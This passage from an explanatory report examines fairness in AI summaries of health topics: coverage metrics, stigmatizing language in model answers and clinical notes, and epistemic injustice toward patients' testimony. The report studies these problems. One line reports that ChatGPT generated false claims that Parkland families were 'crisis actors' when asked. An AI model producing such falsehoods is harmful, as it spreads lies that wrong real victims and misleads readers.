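Here, O and U measure how strongly recent summaries have over-represented and under-represented the group, C is positive if this summary favors the group, and τ controls how sharply the weight changes. Suppose U is twice O, meaning recent summaries have under-represented the group more than they over-represented it. A good example with C/τ = 1 then gets a weight of 2 / (1 + 0.5) = 1.33, and one with C/τ = −1 gets 2 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. The final weight is the average over all groups.

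The table shows the effect on three small models, averaged over product reviews and two collections of tweets. The scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Equal Coverage, before → after | Coverage Parity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 5.14 → 4.53 | 1.30 → 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.12 → 4.04 | 1.57 → 0.43 |
| Gemma2-9B | 5.11 → 4.15 | 1.35 → 0.46 |

Training reduced Coverage Parity by 62% to 73%, but Equal Coverage by only 12% to 21%. It removed most of the consistent bias, but individual summaries remained nearly as uneven as before.

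FairPO uses Equal Coverage to choose its examples, so a better score on that measure is partly expected. A more independent test had people compare 30 pairs of review summaries, one from a model trained with FairPO and one from a model with standard preference training on the same measure. They found the FairPO summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other fairer in 9. In a model's ratings, FairPO left fluency, relevance and factual accuracy roughly unchanged, while prompting for fairness made the summaries noticeably worse. The summaries were only about 50 words long, and the researchers trained separately for each collection, so it is unclear how well the method would work on long answers about health.

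### Three hard cases

None of these formulas accounts for whether a claim is true. Suppose 40 retrieved pages blame vaccines for autism and ten report the research that found no link. Proportional representation would give the false claim 80% of the summary. Equal Coverage is less harmful, because it doesn't require the summary to endorse anything. "Some people blame vaccines for autism, but research has found no link" contains one statement from each side and scores 0. But if the summary adds two more statements about the research to explain why the claim is false, the 40 pages support one statement in four and the ten support three in four, and the score worsens to 0.25. Someone has to decide which positions deserve space before applying any of these rules, and the principle of due weight is one way to do this.

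The second case is a small group with few documents. Suppose a nonspeaking autistic adult wrote one of 20 retrieved pages. The proportional rule gives that page five words in a 100-word summary, which is too few to say much. Equal Coverage gives it the same claim to coverage as the other pages, but one writer then represents all nonspeaking autistic adults. Models also often over-represent the majority. Llama2-70B did this both when most reviews were negative and when most were positive. If the search returns no page by a nonspeaking autistic adult, neither formula counts the group, and the summary can still get a perfect score.

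Members of a group can also disagree with each other. Some autistic adults say that nothing about them needs treatment, while others want help with traits they find painful. Suppose a system retrieves five accounts of each kind and ten clinical pages, and its summary covers the first kind at 0.8, the second at 0 and the clinical pages at 0.4. If all ten accounts are labeled "first-person", their average is 0.4, the same as for the clinical pages, and EC is 0. If the two kinds of account have separate labels, the same summary has an EC of (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 3 = 0.27.

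### Who defines the groups

Smaller groups can reveal disagreement that larger ones hide, but they can also make the loss of a single voice look minor when other documents repeat each other. In the earlier example, if the summary covers the point repeated by the ten health sites but leaves out the autistic adult entirely, EC is 0.50 with two groups, the sites and the adult. That signals a serious omission. In the simplified form, where all 11 documents are separate groups, EC is 0.17, about the average for a Google overview. It is lower because the many well-covered copies dilute the one loss.

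*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses grouping texts by opinion instead of by author. This would separate the autistic adults who want treatment from those who don't, but it would not show whether a summary took both opinions from clinicians and neither from an autistic person.

Even "the minority" can be defined in more than one way. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and had models summarize them. The researchers identified minority opinions both by asking people whether their view differed from that of most Americans and by using software to find answers that were unusual in meaning. Summaries generally represented both kinds of minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while randomly chosen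 groups of the same size showed almost no gap. Yet the two minorities overlapped by less than 10%. For example, one person who was unsure about tariffs thought this was a minority view, although many others had written much the same. Another linked tariffs to conversations about race, which was rare, but didn't consider their view unusual.

The rule that Boehmer and colleagues propose doesn't need preset groups, because any large enough set of people who would prefer the same statement can claim space for it. It still requires a list of participants, each counted once, and an estimate of how much each would like a given statement, which the researchers got from GPT-4o. A public consultation can supply such a list, but a web search returns pages, so someone has to decide whether a health agency's page, a magazine feature and a patient's post each count as one participant.

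## Stigmatizing words in model output

Stigmatizing language reduces people to a discredited trait or implies that they are to blame for it. One such word can establish most of a frame. "Addict" defines a person by their drug use, and "drug abuser" adds an accusation. "Person with a substance use disorder" attributes the problem to a medical condition, which suggests treatment. According to Recovery Research Institute's *Reducing stigmatizing opioid use attitudes among healthcare providers*, exposure to terms like "substance abuser" is associated with greater support for punitive responses to opioid addiction.

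Person-first language mentions the person before the condition, as in "person with a substance use disorder", while identity-first language puts the condition first, as in "autistic person".

The recommended terms also carry a frame. A word list in *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*, a press release from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, advises against "habit" because it trivializes a medical disorder and against "alcoholism" because it is outdated and non-clinical. Anyone who adopts the list also takes the position that addiction is a disorder, though most clinicians would agree with it.

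### How often models use them

According to the press release, researchers at the hospital group asked 14 models 60 questions about alcohol and drug use. At least one stigmatizing term appeared in 35.4% of the answers. When the researchers added instructions about wording, the figure fell to 6.3%.

Mass General Brigham describes this as an 88% reduction in likelihood, but the share of answers with a stigmatizing term fell by 82%. The 88% matches the fall in the odds, which are the answers with a term divided by the answers without one:

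before: 0.354 / 0.646 = 0.548

after: 0.063 / 0.937 = 0.067

reduction: 1 − 0.067 / 0.548 = 0.88

*Unmasking AI Bias* (Walter, 2025), an article on a treatment-referral website, gives more detail. Twenty questions were about alcohol use disorder, twenty about liver disease caused by alcohol, and twenty about other substance use disorders. Two physicians compared every answer with guidance from two American health institutes, and a third settled disagreements. The most common problems were older phrases such as "alcohol abuse", labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic", and disease names such as "alcoholic cirrhosis". The 35.4% therefore includes many answers that few readers would find insulting.

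Questions about liver disease were more than twice as likely as those about alcohol use disorder to produce a stigmatizing term. Hospitals' own websites may be part of the reason, since models could learn such terms from them. *Stigmatizing Language for Alcohol Use Disorder and Liver Disease* examined the websites of American liver transplant centers and found "alcoholism", "alcoholic" or "alcohol abuse" on 72 of the 82 that described alcohol-related conditions. Among addiction psychiatry websites, 18 of 39 used these terms.

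Longer answers were more likely to contain a stigmatizing term, as expected from their length. Walter gives a rate of about 2.5 terms per 1,000 words. If the terms occurred at random at that rate, 22% of 100-word answers and 63% of 400-word answers would contain at least one. However, in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, a 2026 study of answers about sexually transmitted infections, longer answers tended to get better ratings for destigmatizing language, perhaps because explaining that an infection is common and nobody's fault takes extra words.

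The 14 models date from September 2024, and current ones may do better. De Vries and Schaub (2026) report in *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* that models used labels such as "addict" more often when the user had used them first. They also cite research in which models used person-first language less reliably for addiction than for depression or anxiety.

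### Stigmatizing words in medical notes

Stigmatizing language in a document can affect a model's decisions as well as its vocabulary. Such documents are common in medicine. The Center for Health Care Strategies' *The incidence and disparities in use of stigmatizing language in clinical notes* describes a study of over 500,000 medical notes, in which patients with a substance use disorder were likely to have at least one note with stigmatizing language.

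In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such notes change the treatment that models recommend. Clinical experts wrote a neutral patient note for each of four stigmatized conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then replaced neutral wording with up to 21 stigmatizing phrases, seven of each of three types.

| Type | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note |
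|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

Each condition had 15 versions of the note, each with 128 variations in the patient's name, age and other characteristics. This made 1,920 queries per model and condition, or 69,120 across the four conditions and nine models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In every query, the model chose one of four treatment options, scored from 0 for the least responsive to 100 for the most. For fibromyalgia, the lowest option was to remind the patient to follow medical advice, and the highest added a pain drug and paperwork for adjustments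 at work.

All nine models tended to recommend less treatment after reading stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a statistically significant shift, and additional sentences produced a larger one. Language that expressed doubt reduced the recommended treatment the most. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, gender or age.

The models also filled in a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes toward a patient, including empathy and respect. Scores fell for every model and condition, even where the treatment choice hardly changed.

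Huang and colleagues kept vital signs and laboratory results identical in the paired notes, but the notes differ in content as well as tone. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient missed a refill of his medicine because he had moved and had trouble getting around in a wheelchair. The stigmatizing note mentions the move and the wheelchair, but separately from the statement that he "has been poorly compliant" with the medicine. It also replaces "8–10 pain crises per year" with a statement that he is frequently in the emergency department. A model given this note therefore lacks both the reason he missed his medicine and the number of crises. The experiment is good evidence about framing, which includes what a text omits, but weaker evidence about the effect of individual words.

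The same difference may explain why one remedy disappointed. Huang and colleagues took the most affected model for each condition and had it rewrite the stigmatizing note in neutral language before choosing a treatment. This helped less than letting the model reason at length, which removed only part of the effect. They conclude that models have trouble identifying stigmatizing language. But their instructions also forbade the model to add anything that was not in the note, so a rewrite that softened "poorly compliant" still could not restore the link to the wheelchair.

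*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports that a small Llama model, trained on labeled notes from intensive care units, classified notes as stigmatizing or not with 97.2% accuracy. Such a detector could alert a clinician to look for a missing explanation, which replacing words would not supply.

### How model-written answers affect readers

Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma*, tested whether reading a model's answers changes people's attitudes to opioid addiction. They took questions from Reddit forums on the subject and had GPT-4 answer them in the role of an active Reddit user. American adults read either GPT-4's answers, the top-voted human comments on the same questions, or nothing. Readers were not told who wrote the text. In one experiment, 2,141 people took part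 once, and the readers saw eight questions with answers. In another, 107 people took part for 14 days, with eight new questions a day.

Before and afterward, participants rated statements about addiction medication (such as methadone), people with the condition, and the condition itself, including whether recovery is possible. The table shows the average changes on a five-point scale, where a positive number means less stigma.

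| Attitude toward | Exposure | GPT-4's answers | Reddit comments | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | Once | +0.25 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| Medication | 14 days | +0.44 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| People with the condition | Once | +0.06 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| People with the condition | 14 days | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| The condition | Once | −0.23 | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| The condition | 14 days | +0.19 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

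GPT-4's answers had the clearest benefit on attitudes toward medication, where they did significantly better than both the Reddit comments and reading nothing in both experiments. Compared with reading nothing, they did not significantly improve attitudes toward people with the condition, and after one reading they made attitudes toward the condition itself slightly but significantly worse. They did better than the Reddit comments on all three measures in the larger experiment, partly because the comments made attitudes worse.

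People who began with very approving attitudes tended to become less approving, and those who began with stigmatizing ones tended to improve. Mittal and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers can harm people who already hold approving views. The pattern could also be regression to the mean, since people with extreme scores on one survey usually score closer to the average on the next.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of stigmatizing words, because GPT-4's answers also contained more optimistic and supportive language, and readers found them more credible and informative. The review by de Vries and Schaub nevertheless describes the experiment as a comparison of stigmatizing and destigmatizing text. The 14-day experiment gives one hint that readers pick up the vocabulary they read. Labels such as "addict" or "junkie" were a theme in 37 of 136 short reflections by participants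 who read GPT-4's answers and 50 of 136 by those who read the comments. Only 34 people in each group wrote these reflections, so the difference may be chance.

### Stigma that a word list would miss

A model can avoid every listed word and still reason from a stereotype. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), Sankar, Nafar and colleagues gave eight models 336 prompts each about fictional people, most of whom had symptoms of a mental health condition. The models wrote out their reasoning and then answered questions such as whether they would accept the person as a friend. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the eight, then searched all the models' reasoning, including its own, for categories of stigma that clinical psychologists had developed.

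The study found much more stigma in the models' reasoning than in their answers. In one case, a model was willing to have a woman with symptoms of depression marry into the family, reasoning that her condition was treatable. That leaves open whether someone with an untreatable condition would be welcome. Telling models to act as therapists improved their answers but increased the stigma in their reasoning, partly because they treated ordinary worries as symptoms.

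The researchers work for BetterHelp, an online therapy company, and define stigma broadly. One flagged passage says that a man "shows signs of an eating disorder", although the researchers had written his description to represent one. With a stricter threshold, the gap between reasoning and answers remained for most models but disappeared for the Llama models.

The language of the prompt also matters. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B matching questionnaires about mental illness in English and Chinese. Stigma scores were higher in Chinese on every measure for GPT-4o and on all but one for Qwen3. Some questions were about what most people think, so higher scores on those may partly reflect the models' judgment of public opinion. The models also missed more stigmatizing content in Chinese. GPT-4o caught 47% of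 it in English and 43% in Chinese.

### Should models follow official word lists?

The fall from 35.4% to 6.3% shows that models can largely follow a word list, but not that patients find the answers more respectful, because the physicians judged the answers against the same kind of guidance that the instructions were meant to enforce. Mass General Brigham itself recommends that patients and families help refine the definitions.

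Official bodies mostly agree on using person-first language for addiction. Sundaram, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *There's a lot of people who love them*, cite guidance favoring it from the US National Institutes of Health and the American Medical Association, among others. They also cite a study in which patients at methadone clinics preferred "person with an addiction" and "person with substance use disorder".

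For autism, the same rule would go against most autistic people's wishes. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 87% of autistic adults in the United States preferred identity-first language. In its list, the hospital objects to "addict" partly because the word is identity-first. If that were a fault in itself, "autistic person" would be faulty too. A better explanation is that many autistic people regard autism as part of who they are, while many people with an addiction see it as an illness they want to recover from. Still, some respondents did not prefer identity-first language, and a survey of American adults cannot settle what to call a child or someone in another country.

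People who use drugs disagree about the word "addict." Sundaram and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians and 11 patients who use or recently used drugs at a hospital in Boston. One patient refused to say "I'm an addict" even at Narcotics Anonymous meetings, where members customarily introduce themselves that way. Another was comfortable using the word but disliked hearing it from others. A third had no objection: "I'm a user, I'm an addict, so what?" Many patients wanted plain language and to be called by their names.

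Most of the clinicians supported person-first language, but some found it wordy or considered it political correctness. One intensive care physician complained of spending more time finding the right word than caring for the patient. Several patients and clinicians said that behavior matters more than vocabulary. The sample was small, and Sundaram and colleagues recruited many of the clinicians through the hospital's opioid task force, so support for person-first language may be weaker elsewhere.

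Context also makes a list of stigmatizing words less reliable. Rizvi and colleagues collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit and had three trained annotators decide whether each one was ableist, meaning that it devalued disabled people. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.25. One example they used to train the annotators was "At least I am not autistic." Adding "at least" to a statement of fact makes the speaker sound relieved, although no word in the sentence would appear on a list.

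Whether a sentence is stigmatizing can also depend on who says it. A sentence that sorts autistic people into "high-functioning" and "low-functioning" may be demeaning when an outsider writes it, but an autistic person asking for advice could write it too. A system that removed both would silence some of the people it was meant to protect, much as the word-list filter flagged harmless sentences about transgender people. Of the 100 sentences that annotators disagreed about most, 48 used medical terminology or stereotypes, so annotators were often divided over the clinical vocabulary that an official list might recommend.

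### Replace the word, quote it or follow the speaker

A more basic objection to word lists is that cleaning up a text can erase what it said. Suppose a woman writes this on a forum:

> I'm an addict, four years clean. My clinic still has "drug abuser" in my file, and every new doctor reads it before they meet me.

A model could replace the stigmatizing words, quote them with attribution, or adopt the woman's own usage. The three summaries might read as follows.

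A woman with a substance use disorder, who has tested negative for four years, says new doctors read about her condition before they meet her.

A woman who calls herself "an addict, four years clean" says her clinic's file still describes her as a "drug abuser", and that new doctors read this before they meet her.

An addict who has been clean for four years says that new doctors see her described as a drug abuser before they meet her.

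The first version would pass a word-list check, but it loses her complaint about the word in her file. It also turns four years without drugs into four years of test results, because the hospital's list replaces "clean" with "testing negative". Similarly, if a politician called people "junkies" and a summary reported a remark about "people who use drugs", readers would not learn that the politician had insulted anyone.

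Replacing a stigmatizing term can also introduce factual errors. Until 2013, the main American diagnostic manual treated alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence as separate diagnoses. If a summary of an older study changes "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol use disorder", the current diagnosis that covers both, it may misstate which patients took part.

Replacing a stigmatizing word works best when the word adds no information. For example, if a transplant center's page says that "alcoholics" need six months of follow-up, a summary can say "people with alcohol use disorder" instead. The model, rather than the source, is also responsible for wording that the summary doesn't quote or attribute.

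Quotation keeps the evidence and shows whose word it is, but it also repeats the insult to readers, some of whom may be its targets. Quotation marks can also suggest disbelief. In the stigmatizing notes from *Artificial Intolerance*, a patient misses his medicine because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy, and another is angry that doctors have not diagnosed his "disease". Attributing only one side's view can have the same effect. In the same notes, the patient "claims" or "reportedly" does things, while the clinician's opinions appear as fact. Summary A of the three autism passages similarly stated the manual's view outright and attributed the other to "one adult". A summary that quotes the woman's "addict" should therefore also make clear that "drug abuser" is the clinic's description.

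Using the speaker's own terms respects how people describe themselves, and for autism it usually works well. If the autistic adult writes "I am autistic", a summary has no reason to change this to "has autism spectrum disorder". But the third summary of the forum post turns the woman's word for herself, "addict", into the model's description of her, which is the kind of use one of the Boston patients objected to. A summary of several people's accounts also cannot follow everyone's preferences when they differ.

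Models that repeat labels from the user's question also follow the wrong person's usage. If a user asks how to help "my junkie brother", the brother, not the user, has the claim to choose the word.

For most summaries, combining these approaches seems best. In its own wording, a model can use the terms that, as far as surveys show, most of the people concerned prefer. These are person-first for addiction and identity-first for autistic adults in the United States. The model can keep a person's self-description if it attributes it to them, and quote a stigmatizing word when the word is part of what happened. The forum post would then become "A woman in recovery, who calls herself an addict, says that her clinic's file still labels her a 'drug abuser'." None of the studies above tested this combination on readers, so the case for preferring it to simple replacement is based on argument alone.

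## First-person accounts as evidence

A first-person account is testimony from someone who has lived with the condition or situation described. It usually contains several kinds of claim, and it is better evidence for some than for others. The woman on the forum has more right than anyone else to decide what a summary calls her. If she had also written that childhood trauma causes addiction, she would have no special authority on that point, even if her own childhood were part of the evidence.

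### Four claims in one post

A woman with myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), might write a post that mentions graded exercise therapy, which increases a patient's activity in planned steps. ME/CFS is a long-term illness that causes profound fatigue and gets worse after exertion.

> After a shower I have to lie down for an hour. I did three weeks of graded exercise, and since then I can't manage the stairs. When people call this "tiredness" I want to scream. It all started with a virus.

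Her first sentence describes what the illness is like. Nobody else can feel her exhaustion, so her word is strong evidence, though she could still misjudge it. Byrne (2020), in *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*, points out that people with depression sometimes realize only afterward how lonely they were. A clinician may also help a patient put an experience into words.

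The second sentence is good evidence that she got worse after the exercise, but weaker evidence that the exercise caused this, because she might have been getting worse anyway. The evidence for causation would be stronger if she had recovered after stopping and relapsed after starting again, or if many patients had independently described the same sequence.

She is the authority on which words hurt her, though other patients may not mind "tiredness". *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito, 2025), which is mainly about transgender women, goes further and argues that people should control both the terms others use for their experience and their own credibility. Control over terms is reasonable for names and self-descriptions, but control over credibility is hard to accept for claims about causes, which can be sincere and still wrong.

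Her last sentence is such a claim. She can report that an infection came first, which is a useful clue. To find out whether infections cause ME/CFS, researchers have to compare people who had them with people who did not. The cause is still unclear, as Walter notes in *ME/CFS and the emotional toll of persistent disbelief* (2026), and no definitive biological test exists.

A summary that reports every claim in a patient's post with the same confidence will misstate some of them. It would be needlessly skeptical to write "One patient believes that she needs to lie down after a shower", but too confident to write "ME/CFS starts with a virus".

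### Fricker's two injustices

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the best-known account of what is wrong with disbelieving people unfairly. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses that term for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. For example, in the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge suspects Ripley of murdering her fiancé, Dickie. Dickie's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains, Marge had a fact to go on, because Ripley had the rings that Dickie had told her he would never take off. The father's prejudice wrongs Marge and also keeps him from learning what happened to his son.

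Fricker argues that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, so they need not believe everyone. She does not count an honest mistake about someone's credibility as an injustice. In one of her examples, a philosopher looks up a man online, finds him listed under medical sciences and gives his views on ethics little weight. The man is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department, so the philosopher has misjudged him, but not out of prejudice.

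The other kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of an experience because the people who have it are excluded from shaping shared ideas. Before "sexual harassment" had a name, women had trouble explaining what was happening to them at work, even to themselves. *Lost and changed meaning in life of people with Long Covid* gives the recent example of Eric, a patient who felt disbelieved and said of his symptoms that "there aren't words for it yet". Some of that gap may not be unjust, though, since any new disease will lack words at first.

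The argument against discounting first-person accounts has five steps:

1. People with a condition know things about it that others do not.
2. Hearers should give speakers as much credibility as the evidence supports.
3. Prejudice against ill or stigmatized people often pushes their credibility below that level.
4. Hearers then miss knowledge they could have had.
5. The speaker is wronged too, because the ability to give others knowledge is part of being a rational person.

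In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, Kidd and Carel (2016) defend the third step for healthcare, arguing that negative stereotypes and the way modern medicine works make ill people especially vulnerable to both injustices. The fifth step is the most philosophical, but someone who rejects it still has a reason to care about the fourth, because when a summary leaves out what patients know, its readers don't learn it.

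### Objections and replies

People who post on forums select themselves. Suppose 1,000 people try a treatment and it harms 100 of them. If 40% of those harmed write about it and only 5% of the others do, the forum will have 40 posts reporting harm and 45 reporting none. Nearly half the posts describe harm, although the true rate is 10%. A summary should not use forum posts to estimate how common something is. The 40 posts still show that some people got worse and how it happened, and they give researchers a reason to look for harm in a proper sample.

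People with the same condition also disagree with each other. For example, autistic adults disagree about treatment, and people who use drugs disagree about the word "addict". This is a reason not to treat one account as representative, but it doesn't justify ignoring them all, just as disagreement among clinicians doesn't make their views worthless.

The objection that experience does not settle causes is correct. A parent may truthfully report that a child's first signs of autism appeared soon after a vaccination. But vaccines do not cause autism, so a summary that rejects the parent's explanation is not an injustice to the parent. Under Fricker's rule, the evidence lowers the explanation's credibility. The parent may still be the best source on what the child's first signs were.

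Byrne also argues that doubt about patients can be legitimate. Other researchers had treated some British family doctors' remarks about ME/CFS as signs of prejudice, including one doctor's worry that the diagnosis could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Byrne replies that this could equally be a sensible concern about how labels affect people. A slow diagnosis isn't proof of prejudice either, since without a test a doctor has to rule out other illnesses first. Byrne accepts that some cases are clearly prejudice, such as when a doctor uses a patient's past depression to dismiss everything the patient says. Borrowing a phrase from the psychiatrist Ronald Pies, Byrne says patients' accounts deserve respect but not credulity.

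This is a good reason to be careful about accusing doctors. It matters less for judging a summary, because readers lose the same information whether prejudice or honest doubt kept it out.

### Extending the idea to generative AI

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends Fricker's ideas from people to programs that produce text and images, and distinguishes four forms of injustice.

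| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudice from its training data | ChatGPT repeated the lie that grieving families of the 2018 Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors" |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to discredit a group | A guide on the forum 4chan explained how to make racist images with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator |
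| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents an experience because it lacks the cultural understanding | Midjourney gave people from many cultures and periods the same broad American smile |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | A model gives some groups worse information than others | GPT-3.5 gave different death tolls for the same airstrikes in different languages |

Kay and colleagues add a condition to Fricker's account of testimonial injustice for cases involving AI. People must also give the program too much credibility and believe it over the person it discredits. A summary that dismisses patients' accounts, for example, does them little harm if nobody trusts it.

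It is less clear that a model can commit testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, which requires a morally bad judgment by the hearer. If a model learned to belittle ME/CFS from texts that belittled it, it arguably passes on an injustice that people committed earlier. By contrast, a search summary that makes little use of a forum post because the post is short is closer to Fricker's honest mistake, though the knowledge in the post is still lost.

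Hermeneutical ignorance may be the most relevant form for summaries of testimony. An example would be a model summarizing the autistic adult's "nothing in me needs fixing" as "copes well with symptoms", which assumes the view of autism that the adult was rejecting.

The examples in the table are from 2023 or earlier and do not show how often such failures occur. The Parkland example comes from a test in which NewsGuard asked for false stories, and ChatGPT supplied them for 80 of 100 requests. As a remedy, Kay and colleagues propose asking members of a group which stories are used to discredit them, testing whether models repeat those stories, and letting the group judge the results. They also warn that any program that scores credibility automatically could itself cause testimonial injustice.

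### What happens to life stories

In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (April 2026) tested how models summarize long first-person accounts. They used 154 interviews in which American adults described their lives as chapters of a book, speaking about 3,000 words each on average. The participants were 57% white and 43% Black, and 64% were women. Because the interviews are confidential, no model had seen them in training, and the researchers could not use commercial models. They instead ran three small open models on secure machines: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

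Each model summarized every story five times, in five to seven sentences about how the person finds meaning in life, and listed the person's core values. The researchers then repeated this with a sentence in the prompt that gave the person's race and gender. They measured three things:

- Wording and meaning: how many of a summary's words also appear in the interview, and how close the two are in meaning.
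- Emotion and psychological state: how often a text mentions subjects such as family or leisure, how positive it is, how much strength and control it conveys, and how warm or competent its language is.
- Themes: whether a value such as "hard work" appears more or less often once the model knows the person's race and gender.

For the second group of measures, the change from interview to summary is

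change = 2(m − f) / (|m| + |f|)

where f is the interview's score and m the average score of its summaries. If words about family make up 2% of an interview and 3% of its summaries, the change is 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4.

The summaries reused the interviewees' words to about the same extent for all groups, but preserved their meaning better for some groups than for others. The smaller Llama's summaries were closer in meaning to the interviews for white men than for Black men and women, and the larger Llama's were closer for white men than for white women. Qwen's summaries were furthest from the interviews for Black men.

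The emotional changes partly followed stereotypes. Summaries made white men's stories more positive and increased their apparent competence the most. Black men's stories became warmer in all three models and also conveyed more strength and control in both Llama models. The models emphasized work for Black women and leisure for white women. But these groups also told different stories, and some stories may change more than others in a short summary, whoever tells them.

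The theme test avoids this problem because the story stays the same and only the label changes. When the prompt identified the interviewee as a Black man, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often. The larger Llama listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women, and the smaller Llama listed perseverance less often for Black women.

Three psychology students already working with the interviews, one of them a doctoral student, then read eight of them in full and rated the summaries. The table gives average accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4 and the share of ratings that reported a stereotype.

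| Model | Accuracy: Black / white | Accuracy: women / men | Racial stereotypes: Black / white | Gender stereotypes: women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.92 / 3.33 | 3.54 / 2.71 | 21% / 0% | 8% / 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.88 / 2.54 | 2.96 / 2.46 | 8% / 0% | 8% / 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.71 / 2.71 | 2.92 / 2.50 | 21% / 0% | 12% / 33% |

All three models summarized men's stories less accurately than women's, and with more gender stereotypes. The students found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's stories. Accuracy had no consistent racial pattern. One model was more accurate for white interviewees, another was more accurate for Black interviewees, and the third was equally accurate for both. With only four men and four women, one person's unusual life could account for much of the difference between groups, and the students' agreement was moderate (a kappa of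 0.44).

More seriously, the students' written comments show that the models often left out or played down the gravest events in a person's life. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and another summary mentioned a father's murder only in passing. One woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, but her summary did not mention it. The students at first mistakenly believed that the summaries covered the whole interview, but the pattern remained after the researchers removed the comments affected by that mistake.

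In another case, a man described early success at school and then a slide into addiction that he connected with his family. The summary left out the success and described his entire life as having revolved around addiction. Without the turning point, the addiction no longer has a cause in the story and seems to be simply who he is. The summary lost the order of events in his life, on which he was a good source. Another model described a Black interviewee's account of growing up with few positive encounters with white people as "hatred for white people".

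Subbiah and colleagues call their results a "positionality portrait", after the statements in which social scientists explain how their own background may affect their interpretations. They acknowledge that many of the shifts are small. They also made many comparisons, so a few differences may be due to chance, and those that appear in all three models are the most credible. The study has no human summaries scored in the same way, so it can't show whether people would have done better. The prompt may have contributed as well, since a question about finding meaning in life invites an uplifting answer. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more biased, but their evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and we can infer little from it about current commercial ones.

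### Graded exercise for ME/CFS

ME/CFS patients' reports conflicted with official advice for years before the advice changed. Some of the disbelief these patients met fits Fricker's description. In 1955 an illness affected almost 300 staff at London's Royal Free Hospital. According to Walter, two psychiatrists in 1970 reinterpreted the outbreak as "epidemic hysteria", partly because so many of those affected were women.

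In August 2007 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England, issued its first guideline on myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). According to a timeline from NICE (2021), the charity Action for ME objected that the guideline put too much emphasis on graded exercise and cognitive behavioral therapy, a talking treatment, and considered the evidence for both inadequate and unrepresentative.

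The British PACE trial was meant to help settle the matter. It randomly assigned 641 patients to specialist medical care alone or with one of three additions: graded exercise, cognitive behavioral therapy, or pacing, in which patients try to stay within the limits of their energy. *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* describes how the researchers worked with the patient charity Action for ME to add pacing, which the charity's members had rated the most helpful approach in surveys.

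The results, published in 2011, favored the treatments that the charity had doubted. *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, by three of the trial's researchers, Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), reports that graded exercise and cognitive behavioral therapy improved fatigue and physical function more than pacing or specialist care alone. The figures for harm also favored these two treatments. *A scoping review of ‘Pacing’ for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* reports that physical function got worse in 11% of the graded exercise group and 9% of the cognitive behavioral therapy group, compared with 18% of those with specialist care alone and 25% of the pacing group.

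Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) then reanalyzed the trial in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*. They objected that the published analyses did not consistently follow the plan the researchers had set in advance, and argued that under that plan the evidence for both treatments was weak. Sharpe and colleagues defended their conclusions. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) replied in *Response* that the PACE researchers saw a trial's plan as a draft they could improve, while the critics saw it as a contract. Kindlon belongs to the Irish ME/CFS Association, so part of the challenge came from a patient organization, as a statistical argument rather than testimony.

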